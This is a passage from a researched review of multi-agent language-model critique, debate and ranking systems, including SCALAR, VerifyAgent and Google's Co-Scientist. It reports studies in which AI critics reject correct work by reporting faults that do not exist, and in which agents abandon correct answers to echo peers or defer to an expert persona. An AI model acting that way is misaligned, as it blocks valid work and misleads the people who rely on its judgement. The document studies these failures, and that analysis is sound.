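SCALAR's critic can read the reference solution, but its instructions forbid it to disclose it. The critic can use the solution to identify wrong steps and check the final result, so the 70B critic has far better information than its proposer, even though they share the same weights. The rise from 67.3 to 80.7 therefore measures how well a proposer uses informed feedback, and is little evidence of whether a model can find its own mistakes. Niarchos and colleagues compare the arrangement to supervised tutoring.

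The judge's verdict, which also depends on the reference solution, decides when the loop stops. This protects correct drafts from revision, as in the self-correction experiments that Huang, Chen and colleagues criticised.

Some of the gain could also come from repeated attempts. If each fresh attempt at the string theory problem had a 12.6 per cent chance of passing, four attempts would produce a pass in 41.7 per cent of runs, the rate the 70B model reached with criticism. The real chance of passing on a fresh attempt may be lower, in which case the comments helped. A control group that received only "try again" would show whether they did.

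*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind on questions with known answers. A model had up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, it either was told only that the answer was wrong or received comments from a model that had seen the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the comments. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent with detailed comments from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Detailed comments can therefore help much more than retrying alone, at least when the critic knows the answer.

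However, the solvers levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. For the two Claude 3.7 models on four of the tests, between 62.8 and 100 per cent of the remaining errors occurred because the solver did not properly use clear and accurate feedback. A language model classified the errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 96 per cent of the cases they checked. The solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain why it failed to use the feedback.

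As a mechanical remedy, Jiang and colleagues generated 25 new answers, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This improved results on every type of task, but scores still fell short of the target. Different models resisted feedback on different questions, so when a proposer repeatedly ignores good criticism, switching the proposer to another model may help more than rewriting the critic's prompt.

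The critic of an AI scientist has no answer key. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* studies a situation closer to this, since its reviewer never saw the correct answer. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions to 100 olympiad problems and revised those it rejected, accuracy rose from 52 to 58 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.146). The paper allowed only one revision and used easier problems, so this gain is not directly comparable with SCALAR's. Unlike SCALAR, the paper tests whether the critic can recognise an error.

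### Where the score stops rising

An average gain combines runs that pass at once, runs that improve and runs that get nowhere. To separate them, Niarchos and colleagues plotted how much a draft's score changed in the next round against its current score:

v(s) = average of (next score − current score), over drafts with a score near s

If v(40) is 15, drafts with about 40 points gain 15 on average in the next round. Where the curve falls to zero, another round of criticism does not improve drafts on average. On the field-correlation problem, both DeepSeek models kept improving until they reached high scores. On the string theory problem, both models' curves crossed zero near 63, below the 80 points needed to pass. The 8B model's curve had a similar crossing on the particle problem, but the 70B model improved through most of the score range.

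A crossing near 63 could mean that drafts get stuck there, but it could also arise if the proposer started afresh in every round. If each revision were an unrelated attempt with an average score of 63, a draft scoring 40 would gain 23 points on average, and one scoring 80 would lose 17. The curve would cross zero at 63 even though no draft was stuck. The slope helps distinguish these cases. Unrelated attempts produce a line that falls by one point for every point of current score, while drafts that barely change produce a curve close to zero over a wide range. Niarchos and colleagues define the crossing only as a point where the average improvement is zero, which is compatible with both.

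In either case, the loop had reached its limit on this problem. The critic had the solution and both proposers had several rounds to use its comments, yet more than half of the runs still failed. Replacing the 8B proposer with the 70B one raised the pass rate only from 34.0 to 41.7 per cent. The two models also differ in more than size, since DeepSeek adapted the smaller from Qwen3 and the larger from Llama.

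SCALAR covers only three problems, all from standard textbooks, and their solutions may have been in the models' training data. It tests those three in detail, with 2,700 runs, but its results can't establish how often a loop would stall on physics problems in general.

### Harsher critics without an answer key

When the critic has to find the errors itself, its instructions can greatly change its verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether programs met a written specification, without letting them run the code. Each task came with a correct program and a faulty one. The instructions called for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a repair. The table shows the share of correct programs that the models rejected on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

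| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

GPT-4o's false acceptance rate fell from 2.4 per cent to zero at the same time. If half of the candidates are correct, the longest prompt raises precision from about 97 to 100 per cent, but the critic discards almost three quarters of the correct programs. That may be acceptable for medical software but not for a search in which correct candidates are rare. Reasons for wrongly rejecting a program included alleged logic errors (48.2 per cent of cases) and requirements that were not in the specification (14.1 per cent). Asking models to explain and repair faults apparently leads some of them to report faults that do not exist.

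The critic's tone matters most if the proposer believes the critic. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six critic prompts, ranging from adversarial through constructive to minimal, on cleaning data tables, again with known solutions. All the variants tested helped models find faulty cells, raising F1 by 12.3 to 27.2 points. All six made models worse at filling in missing values, by 1.5 to 10.5 points. When the task was to write a whole cleaning procedure, four of the six lowered the score, and the best raised it by only 1.2 points.

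The constructive prompt was the best of those tested for finding faults but among the worst for writing procedures. A checklist prompt was best for procedures but worst for missing values. It asked whether each value already appeared in the table, but the correct value for an empty cell is often not in the table, so the critic rejected 66.3 per cent of valid entries.

Parmar and colleagues explain these results by comparing the errors a critic repairs with the correct work it damages. Let g be the share of items the proposer already has right, c the share the critic judges correctly, and r the chance that the proposer repairs an error once the critic has found it. Criticism helps if

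(1 − g)·c·r > g·(1 − c)

Suppose the proposer gets 80 per cent of items right. If repair always succeeds, as when the proposer only has to withdraw a false alarm, criticism helps once the critic is more than 80 per cent accurate. If repair succeeds one time in five, as Parmar and colleagues estimate for open-ended work, the critic must be more than 95 per cent accurate to help. A critic that is equally accurate on two tasks can therefore help on one and do harm on the other.

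Parmar and colleagues' adversarial critic raised 23.5 objections per task, compared with 2.9 for a critic told to verify facts. The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4, accepted 95.3 per cent of the adversarial critic's points, and 51.9 per cent of the cleaning steps it added in response addressed problems that did not exist. To make the criticism more reliable, they let the critic run code on the table and told the proposer to accept only objections that cited specific evidence from the data. Each score below is the share of a procedure's steps that referred to columns that existed.

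| Setup, Claude Sonnet 4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 0.814 |
| Proposer alone, able to run code | 0.801 |
| Adversarial critic, text only | 0.743 |
| Adversarial critic, able to run code | 0.817 |
| The same, with objections accepted only on evidence | 0.867 |

The paper concludes that a separate adversarial critic is essential, because the ability to run code did not by itself improve the proposer. However, the critic that could run code scored only 1.6 points above the proposer with the same tool. The significant improvement came when the proposer also became more selective about objections, and the comparison doesn't include a lone proposer that applies the same standard to its own doubts. The results are therefore good evidence for testing objections against data, but weaker evidence that a second agent has to raise them.

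### Opposed roles and the similarity guard

VerifyAgent assigns opposite goals to two agents instead of changing one critic's tone. The system searches for relevant papers, breaks the hypothesis into claims and marks each one as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. For each supported claim, it must quote a short passage from a paper's abstract. Eze tested it on 40 research hypotheses about language models, half about their reasoning and half about multi-agent systems. Every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1 32B at temperature zero.

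An advocate looks for evidence in favour of the claims, and a skeptic looks for contrary results, weak methods and overgeneralisation. They work in separate calls, so neither reads the other's argument before making its own. A third agent, the arbitrator, weighs both sides and updates the status of each claim.

Because both sides come from one model, they may produce much the same points despite their roles. A similarity guard checks for this. A small embedding model turns each claim into a vector, and the program averages the vectors for each side and calculates

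similarity = cosine of the angle between the two averages

A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. If the value exceeds 0.85, both agents run again, and each receives a list of the other's claims, which it may not repeat.

Eze compared this design with a symmetric debate, in which both sides had identically structured prompts, and with a single critic that reviewed the claims once.

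| Measure | Opposed roles | Symmetric debate | Single critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two sides | 0.852 | 0.918 | – |
| Claims marked as contested | 22.0% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| Diversity of claims | 0.539 | 0.467 | 0.512 |

The difference in similarity is significant (p < 0.000001), so the changes clearly affected what the two sides wrote. But the design combines opposed prompts with a guard that acts directly on similarity, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The average similarity of 0.852 is also just above the guard's threshold, so in many runs even agents with opposite instructions overlapped enough to count as too similar.

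Lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement, because embeddings mainly reflect subject matter. "Debate improves accuracy" and "debate does not improve accuracy" contradict each other, but their embeddings are probably close together. A claim about memory and one about sample size may be far apart without conflicting. The guard can stop the agents from repeating each other, but it can't ensure that they disagree about the same claim.

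### Whether more contested claims mean better judgement

The single critic marked 20.1 per cent of claims as contested, only 1.9 points fewer than the opposed roles. The symmetric debate marked fewer than either, and diversity followed the same pattern. On these figures, opposed prompts mostly recover what was lost by replacing the single critic with a symmetric debate.

The audit of evidence was also inconclusive. A separate classifier estimated whether each quotation supported its claim, and an embedding model checked whether the two were about the same topic. With opposed roles, 21.7 per cent of claims were unsupported, compared with 25.9 per cent with the single critic, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The classifier's average support scores were almost identical, at 0.338 and 0.340.

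The 40 hypotheses have no expert labels showing which claims researchers dispute, so VerifyAgent's higher rate could reflect better judgement, an instruction to object, or both. Suppose researchers dispute 20 of 100 claims. One critic contests 15 claims, all among the 20. Another contests 22, but only 12 are among the 20. The second critic contests more claims but judges worse, because it misses eight disputed claims and wrongly contests ten others.

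Debate experiments on questions with known answers are less encouraging. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and disagrees when necessary to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Two copies of Qwen3-32B answered common-sense questions together in 45 settings, including one without any such prompt. Accuracy ranged from 81.98 to 83.87 per cent and was lowest when both copies were peacemakers. One copy working alone scored 85.50 per cent.

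In debates between two copies without special prompts, when only one copy began with the right answer, the two failed to agree on it in 81.7 per cent of cases. Yao and colleagues found that debaters who abandoned correct answers tended to echo the other side without reasoning of their own. Across their settings, the best pairs often combined a debater prompted to be more agreeable with one prompted to be more independent, but among copies of Qwen the improvement over debates without these prompts was only about a quarter of a point.

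Changing a critic's prompt may have limited effect because the model influences the verdict more than the role does. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) measured this by having models sort utterances into categories while playing different experts. It used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was roughly 0.68 to 0.90 when one model played different experts, but only about 0.48 to 0.64 when different models played the same expert. Nobody had told the experts to oppose each other, so an adversarial prompt might make them disagree more.

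### When to stop the debate

VerifyAgent also tries to replace a fixed number of rounds with a rule. After each round, it compares the old and new lists of claims:

ΔB = matched claims that changed ÷ number of claims in the longer list

A claim counts as changed if its status is different or its confidence has moved by more than 0.10. If ΔB is at least 0.10, the system runs another round; otherwise it stops. Suppose the list grows from 10 claims to 12, eight claims appear in both versions, and two of those eight move from supported to contested. Then ΔB is 2/12, or about 0.17, so the system runs another round.

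The rule matches claims only if their wording is identical. If the agents reword the two claims in the example as well as changing their status, the program no longer matches them. The six claims it still matches are unchanged, so ΔB is zero and the debate stops, even though the agents have just reversed two conclusions. Added or dropped claims do not count as changes either. Eze acknowledges that the rule can understate how much has changed.

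The experiment barely tested the rule. VerifyAgent normally ends each round by asking the researcher questions, but in the benchmark the reply was always that there was no further context. In 36 of 40 runs, ΔB was zero after the first round.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Average model calls | Runs that stopped with over 30% of claims unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔB | 1.05 | 8.28 | 77.5% |
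| One fixed round | 1.00 | 8.00 | 87.5% |
| Three fixed rounds | 2.92 | 19.52 | 85.0% |

The rule used less than half as many calls as three fixed rounds, but one fixed round used even fewer. The rule left 31 runs with many unresolved claims, compared with 35 for one fixed round. But it averaged 1.05 rounds, which is only two extra rounds across all 40 runs, so it can account for at most two runs of that four-run difference. A test where new information arrives between rounds is needed to show whether ΔB can recognise the right moment to stop.

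Other stopping rules do not depend on exact wording. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when the answer's meaning has hardly changed for several rounds and a separate quality score has stopped improving. This rule would treat a reworded claim as unchanged, and the quality condition guards against settling too early on a poor answer. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model rates how closely the agents agree after each round, and a statistical test of the ratings determines when to stop. This rule is meant to save computation and does not itself improve the answer.

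*From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that stopping as soon as all agents agree is fast but locks in answers on which they are unanimously wrong. Its alternative rule uses questions with known answers to calibrate how much support an answer needs. The rule keeps every answer it cannot exclude at a chosen error rate and stops when only one remains. It settles fewer cases but is more accurate on those it settles. This caution matters most for copies of one model, because a shared error can make them agree in the first round.

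## Google's Co-Scientist: debate and tournaments among agents of one model

Finding out whether a hypothesis is true often takes an experiment, so a critic that has to accept or reject one without testing it may be guessing. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, relies mainly on comparisons instead. One of its critics repeatedly picks the better of two hypotheses, and a rating system turns the results into a ranking. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) introduced the system, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. *Nature* published a full paper on it in May 2026. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose system whose first tests were mostly in biomedicine.

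### The agents and their tasks

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists six specialised agents:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses based on the literature and data |
| Reflection | Reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate |
| Evolution | Refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses |
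| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Draws general lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal |

A supervisor agent breaks the scientist's goal into tasks and assigns them to the other agents. Every agent runs on Gemini. The generation and evolution agents are proposers, and the reflection and ranking agents are critics. As in Aletheia, the critics share the proposers' model but not their instructions. The system can also search the web and two scientific databases, ChEMBL for drug-like molecules and UniProt for proteins. Most of its computation goes into verifying hypotheses.

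### One hypothesis in the tournament

Suppose a scientist asks why the blue-lit tomato plants in the earlier example grew taller. The generation agent proposes that blue light opens the pores in the leaves, which lets in more carbon dioxide. It may form this hypothesis by reading papers or by simulating a debate among experts, with Gemini writing every expert's arguments.

The reflection agent then reviews the proposal. It first discards obviously flawed ideas in a quick review without a literature search, then compares the rest with published work in a fuller one. In a third kind of review, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately. The proposal here assumes that blue light opens the pores and that a shortage of carbon dioxide was limiting growth in that room. The first assumption is well supported in the literature. The growth records contain nothing about the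 second, so the agent marks it as uncertain.

The hypothesis now enters the tournament with a rating of 1,200. Its first opponent, rated 1,400, is the idea that blue light delays flowering and so leaves more sugar for the stem. The ranking agent reads both hypotheses and their reviews, simulates a debate about their merits and names a winner. The program then updates the ratings with the Elo formula, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess:

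expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. This example uses 32, a common value in chess. The newcomer's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and rises to 1,224.3, while its opponent falls to 1,375.7. If it loses, it drops only 7.7 points, because its expected score was low.

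Google DeepMind compares the tournament to its game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaStar. In Go the rules determine the winner, but in this tournament Gemini picks it, so a hypothesis's rating measures how often Gemini picks it over its rivals.

If the leaf-pore hypothesis keeps winning, the evolution agent may write a version that includes a test in which both groups of plants receive extra carbon dioxide. If the pores explain the height difference between the groups, that difference should shrink. The new version enters the tournament alongside the original, so a bad revision does little harm, whereas in a simple proposer-critic loop it would replace a good draft.

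If no agent notices the radiator below the blue-lit plants, every hypothesis will credit the light, and one of them will still finish first.

### How the tournament directs computation

Debating every pair of hypotheses would take a lot of computation, so Co-Scientist reserves multi-turn debates for top-ranked hypotheses and gives lower-ranked ones a single-turn comparison. It also favours new and highly rated hypotheses when it schedules matches. For example, 100 hypotheses form 4,950 pairs. If a debate takes ten model calls and a single-turn comparison takes one, debating every pair would take 49,500 calls. If each hypothesis instead had ten single-turn comparisons, and the top ten then debated one another, the total would be 950. However, a good hypothesis that loses its first few comparisons may never reach a debate.

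The ranking also affects which new hypotheses appear, because the evolution agent builds on the top-ranked ones. After several rounds, much of the pool may descend from a few early winners, and ten versions of the leaf-pore idea could fill the top ten places. The proximity agent limits this by estimating how similar the hypotheses are and grouping them. The program can then remove near-duplicates, match similar hypotheses against each other and track which areas it has explored. Grouping helps counter the loss of diversity that can occur when agents interact, but it cannot supply an explanation that no agent has proposed.

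Gemini's weights stay the same throughout a run, so the proposers can learn from wins and losses only through text. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and the program adds its summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. If many tomato hypotheses lost because they offered no test, the summary would tell the generation agent to include a test and the reflection agent to check for it. A mistaken objection would spread in the same way. If the ranking agent wrongly dismissed every explanation that involved heat, later proposals would probably avoid heat too.

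### Evidence from Gemini's own ratings

The developers tracked ratings over 203 research goals and divided each run into ten periods. The highest rating and the average of the top ten both rose as the system used more computation. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses improved, because Gemini both generated them and judged the matches.

The highest rating would tend to rise anyway as more hypotheses entered the tournament. In the basic Elo formula, one side gains what the other loses, so the average stays at 1,200 if every hypothesis starts there. But even if all hypotheses were equally good and a coin toss decided each match, chance would spread the ratings. With K at 32 and many matches per hypothesis, the standard deviation would be roughly 54 points. The highest rating would then be about 1,280 among ten hypotheses and about 1,335 among a hundred. Only a larger rise would show that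 Gemini consistently preferred some hypotheses to others.

A more informative comparison uses hypotheses from outside the system. Seven specialists wrote 15 research goals and their own best guesses at the answers. Gottweis and Natarajan report that, with more computation, Co-Scientist produced hypotheses that were rated higher than the specialists' guesses and the output of other models. But Gemini was still the judge, and it may rate its own output too highly, as many language models do. The evolution and meta-review agents had also spent the run adapting Co-Scientist's hypotheses to what Gemini rated highly, which the specialists had no chance to do. This could raise ratings without improving the hypotheses, as training against a fixed critic can.

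### Known answers and expert opinion

The developers tested whether the ratings reflected correctness using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more likely to be correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4 per cent of the questions. Gemini's preferences are therefore somewhat informative about correctness, at least for questions with a settled answer.

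That figure does not show that a tournament is the best way to choose. A majority vote among the same answers would need less computation, and Huang, Chen and colleagues found that voting beat debate on school mathematics. Elo ratings are also relative, so if every answer to a question is wrong, one still finishes first, possibly with as high a rating as a correct answer would get. A scientist therefore cannot tell from a high rating whether any of the proposals is worth testing.

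Experts gave a more independent judgement on 11 of the 15 research goals. They preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of the other models and, on five-point scales, rated them an average of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for likely impact. Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small, but the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) adds that the *Nature* paper's evaluations of novelty and impact were blinded. However, the experts could judge only how promising a proposal looked. In the liver study below, a scientist chose two targets that also had published evidence behind them, and neither worked.

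### Leukaemia drugs

The developers first tried Co-Scientist on finding existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They and their partners assessed its predictions with computational biology, feedback from clinicians and cell experiments. Some suggested drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells at concentrations that patients could plausibly receive. Because specialists helped assess the candidates, these results do not measure the tournament's choices alone.

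Co-Scientist worked more independently in proposing KIRA6, which inhibits IRE1α, an enzyme involved in the cell's response to stress. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the system nominated KIRA6 without additional human input and that nobody had tested it in this cancer before. In cell cultures, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells. Cell survival alone cannot show that KIRA6 worked by blocking IRE1α, the proposed mechanism, and any treatment would still need preclinical and clinical testing.

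### Liver fibrosis

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed laboratory account. In liver fibrosis, collagen and other scar material build up after long-term injury. The scientists asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role in fibrosis of epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. It recommended drugs against three kinds of protein that make or respond to these changes. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, chose two other targets from the literature.

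They tested the drugs on liver organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human stem cells. The growth factor TGFβ triggers scarring in these organoids, and collagen-producing cells glow under a microscope. They added the drugs together with TGFβ and measured the glow over the following days.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less fibrosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
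| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | ZEN-3694, I-BET762 and JQ1 | Yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. This is weak evidence that the system chose better, because if the two successes had fallen at random among the five targets, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three in 30 per cent of cases. A single Gemini prompt might have named the same targets, but the study did not test this. The study shows that the whole system made useful suggestions, but not how much the tournament contributed beyond Gemini's general knowledge.

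The biological result is stronger than the comparison. In an experiment that Co-Scientist had recommended, vorinostat, a cancer drug approved in the US, reduced the number of TGFβ-induced changes in chromatin (DNA and the proteins that package it) by 91 per cent. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced them by 43 per cent. However, the organoids contain no immune cells, which matter in real liver disease. The researchers also added the drugs and TGFβ at the same time, so the experiment tested whether the drugs could prevent scarring. Peltz told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that the team was collecting data on whether vorinostat could reduce existing fibrosis.

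It is less clear how new the idea was. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it suppressed the activation of scar-forming liver cells and reduced fibrosis in rodents. So Co-Scientist could have found support for the idea in published work. The choice still wasn't trivial, because EZH2 inhibitors had also reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models but failed in the organoids.

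### The bacterial puzzle

The third case concerns a question to which José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London already knew the answer. They study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that carries DNA and a tail that attaches to particular hosts. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, cf-PICIs encode heads but no tails, so it was unclear how they reached so many different bacteria.

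According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the researchers deliberately gave the system a question they had already explored. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage, matched the team's experimental result, which had not yet been published. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* and found that some of the other four opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

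This is good evidence that the hypothesis was true, but weak evidence about how reliable the ranking is. A random ordering of the five hypotheses would have put the correct one first 20% of the time. The team also knew the answer when it wrote the question and chose the background material, which may have made the right idea easier to find.

The dispute over novelty centres on that background material, which included the team's own 2023 paper reporting that cf-PICIs take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside cells. Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it did not apply the restriction that had misled the scientists. Penadés has acknowledged that all the necessary information was already published, although in separate pieces that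 the system had to combine.

In a commentary that Clinical Laboratory International summarises, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine similarly observed that the validated hypotheses in the *Nature* results largely recombined published facts. Ranking by a language model probably works best for this kind of idea, because the critics can compare each part with existing papers. They would have less to check if a hypothesis proposed an unfamiliar mechanism, and might prefer a more conventional rival hypothesis.

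### What ranking adds to laboratory work

Even an imperfect ranking can help when experiments are scarce. Suppose a system produces 100 hypotheses, four of them true, and a laboratory can test five. On average, choosing at random would find 0.2 true hypotheses, while choosing the top five would find one if true hypotheses are five times as common there as in the whole set. The other four tests would still fail, but model calls usually cost much less than organoid experiments. As systems generate more ideas, the shortage of experiments gets worse. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

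Experiments can expose a false hypothesis that Gemini ranked highly, but they can't identify a true one that it ranked too low to be tested. More matches would make the ratings steadier but wouldn't correct a bias that affects all of Gemini's comparisons. To estimate how often the ranking misses true hypotheses, a team could test a few randomly chosen low-ranked hypotheses alongside the top-ranked ones. If both groups succeeded equally often, the tournament would be adding little to Gemini's first proposals.

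It is also unknown whether a critic from another model family would rank the hypotheses better. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse described in *Nature* alongside Co-Scientist, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil for a form of macular degeneration, an eye disease. In laboratory tests, the drug caused a 1.89-fold increase in the rate at which retinal cells clear debris. Robin worked on a different disease with different tools, so its success does not show that mixing models helps. In a direct test, Gemini and a model from another family would rank the same hypotheses, and researchers would then try each model's top five in the laboratory.

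## Whether disagreement among copies of a model widens the search

Disagreement between agents can warn that an answer is doubtful, as when Bai and colleagues used a critic's split votes to trigger an experiment. It might also lead a system to ideas that one agent would not reach alone, but disagreement that exposes doubtful answers doesn't necessarily produce new ideas. Two copies of a model could argue over every detail of the blue-light hypothesis without either mentioning the radiator. This matters for discovery because a critic cannot select a good hypothesis that neither copy has proposed.

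### What more samples can recover

The simplest way to get more ideas from a model is to ask it again. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, work out how far this can go. Let q be the chance that one sample contains a correct solution to a given problem. Over many problems,

chance that all k samples miss = average of (1 − q)^k

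As k grows, the misses disappear on every problem where q is above zero but remain where q is zero. The "blind-spot floor" is the share of problems where q is zero.

Suppose a model mentions heat in one of every 100 explanations of the tomato data. At least one of eight samples will mention it about 8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 300 samples about 95 per cent of the time. If the model mentions heat once in a million explanations, 300 samples will include it only 0.03 per cent of the time. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so a blind spot is usually an idea that the model can produce, but too rarely for it to be likely to appear in any practical number of samples.

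Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the patches. It also served as the critics that rejected flawed patches and the comparators that chose between pairs of the remaining ones.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, the model chooses | 76.4% |
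| Eight attempts, perfect choice | 79.0% |
| Sixteen attempts, perfect choice | 79.2% |

In this experiment, a same-model critic chose well. The system failed on 118 tasks, and on 105 of them none of the eight patches was correct. Eight more attempts per task solved only one more task. If each of the 105 tasks had a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, the extra attempts would have solved about eight of them, so the real chances must mostly be much lower, though the experiment cannot show that they are zero.

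Debate differs from repeated sampling because a critic's comment becomes part of the prompt for the next draft. Independent samples all answer the same prompt, so q stays fixed, whereas a comment can make a rare idea likely. This happened with the rolling-circle question, where a copy told to disagree found the answer that the model had missed on reflection. But a comment can also pull every later draft towards one popular idea, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

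### Diversity collapse

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with groups of agents that discussed an AI research topic and then wrote one joint proposal. Most groups ran entirely on DeepSeek-V3. Groups in each arrangement held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals per arrangement.

To measure diversity, a program calculated the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of proposals. The main measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different proposals in a set:

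Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ·ln λ)

Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of proposals. Ten identical proposals have a Vendi score of 1, and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and score 1.38. When five doctoral students in AI judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, the Vendi score agreed with the majority in 87 per cent of cases.

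The roles in the prompts had a large effect. Groups of early-career researchers without a senior member scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Proposals from groups led by a senior expert clustered about as tightly as those from groups with no roles. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to deference, since agents tended to align with the expert and stopped offering alternatives. Seniority alone doesn't explain it, because in discussions among equals, senior personas produced more diverse proposals than junior ones. Using a fixed set of experts might also reduce diversity by leading every discussion to combine the same fields.

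Larger groups added little diversity. As the number of agents rose from three to seven, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, mostly because the divisor grew. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, an increase of roughly 6 per cent. Each discussion produced one proposal regardless of group size, whereas seven agents working separately could have written seven.

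When single models wrote proposals without discussion, the more capable and more heavily aligned ones (those trained more to follow instructions and human preferences) tended to produce a narrower range of proposals, with little gain in quality. The models also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment. Groups of agents running on GPT-5.1 stayed within much the same narrow range regardless of their roles or how they communicated.

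Chen and colleagues also varied which messages each agent could read. In the standard arrangement, every agent saw the whole discussion. In the nominal group technique, agents first wrote down their ideas privately, and these discussions began with the greatest diversity. A third arrangement split the agents at random into new subgroups each round. Diversity in the subgroups recovered midway through the discussion, and late in the discussion they had the highest share of critical replies, as judged by a language model. With the reasoning model o1-mini, subgroups appeared to reduce diversity, but that comparison also varied the agents' personas.

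Within a single discussion, the ideas became more varied over the rounds even as the group settled on a general direction. A reader of one transcript would therefore see many new points, but the 50 discussions on that topic could still end in similar proposals. A team has to compare a loop's separate runs to find out whether it is exploring.

### Better proposals and more varied ones

Low diversity may be acceptable if the proposals are better. *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by largely the same team, used similar groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents but measured the quality of their proposals. Qwen3-32B read 1,000 proposals from each arrangement and gave each proposal a score out of ten.

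| Arrangement | Overall quality |
|---|---|
| One agent, revising its own work | 7.75 |
| Group without a leader | 8.21 |
| Group with a leader | 8.32 |
| Mixed seniority | 8.48 |
| Experts from different fields | 8.52 |
| Early-career researchers only | 7.73 |

In a blind comparison of 40 pairs of proposals, people preferred the group's proposal in 87.5 per cent of cases, so the evidence for improvement does not rest only on one model's scores. But the rubric somewhat favours groups. The interdisciplinary teams gained most on "integration depth", which measures how well a proposal combines different perspectives, and only 0.34 points on workability. The study also did not match computation, and three agents working over several rounds write much more text before their final proposal than one agent does.

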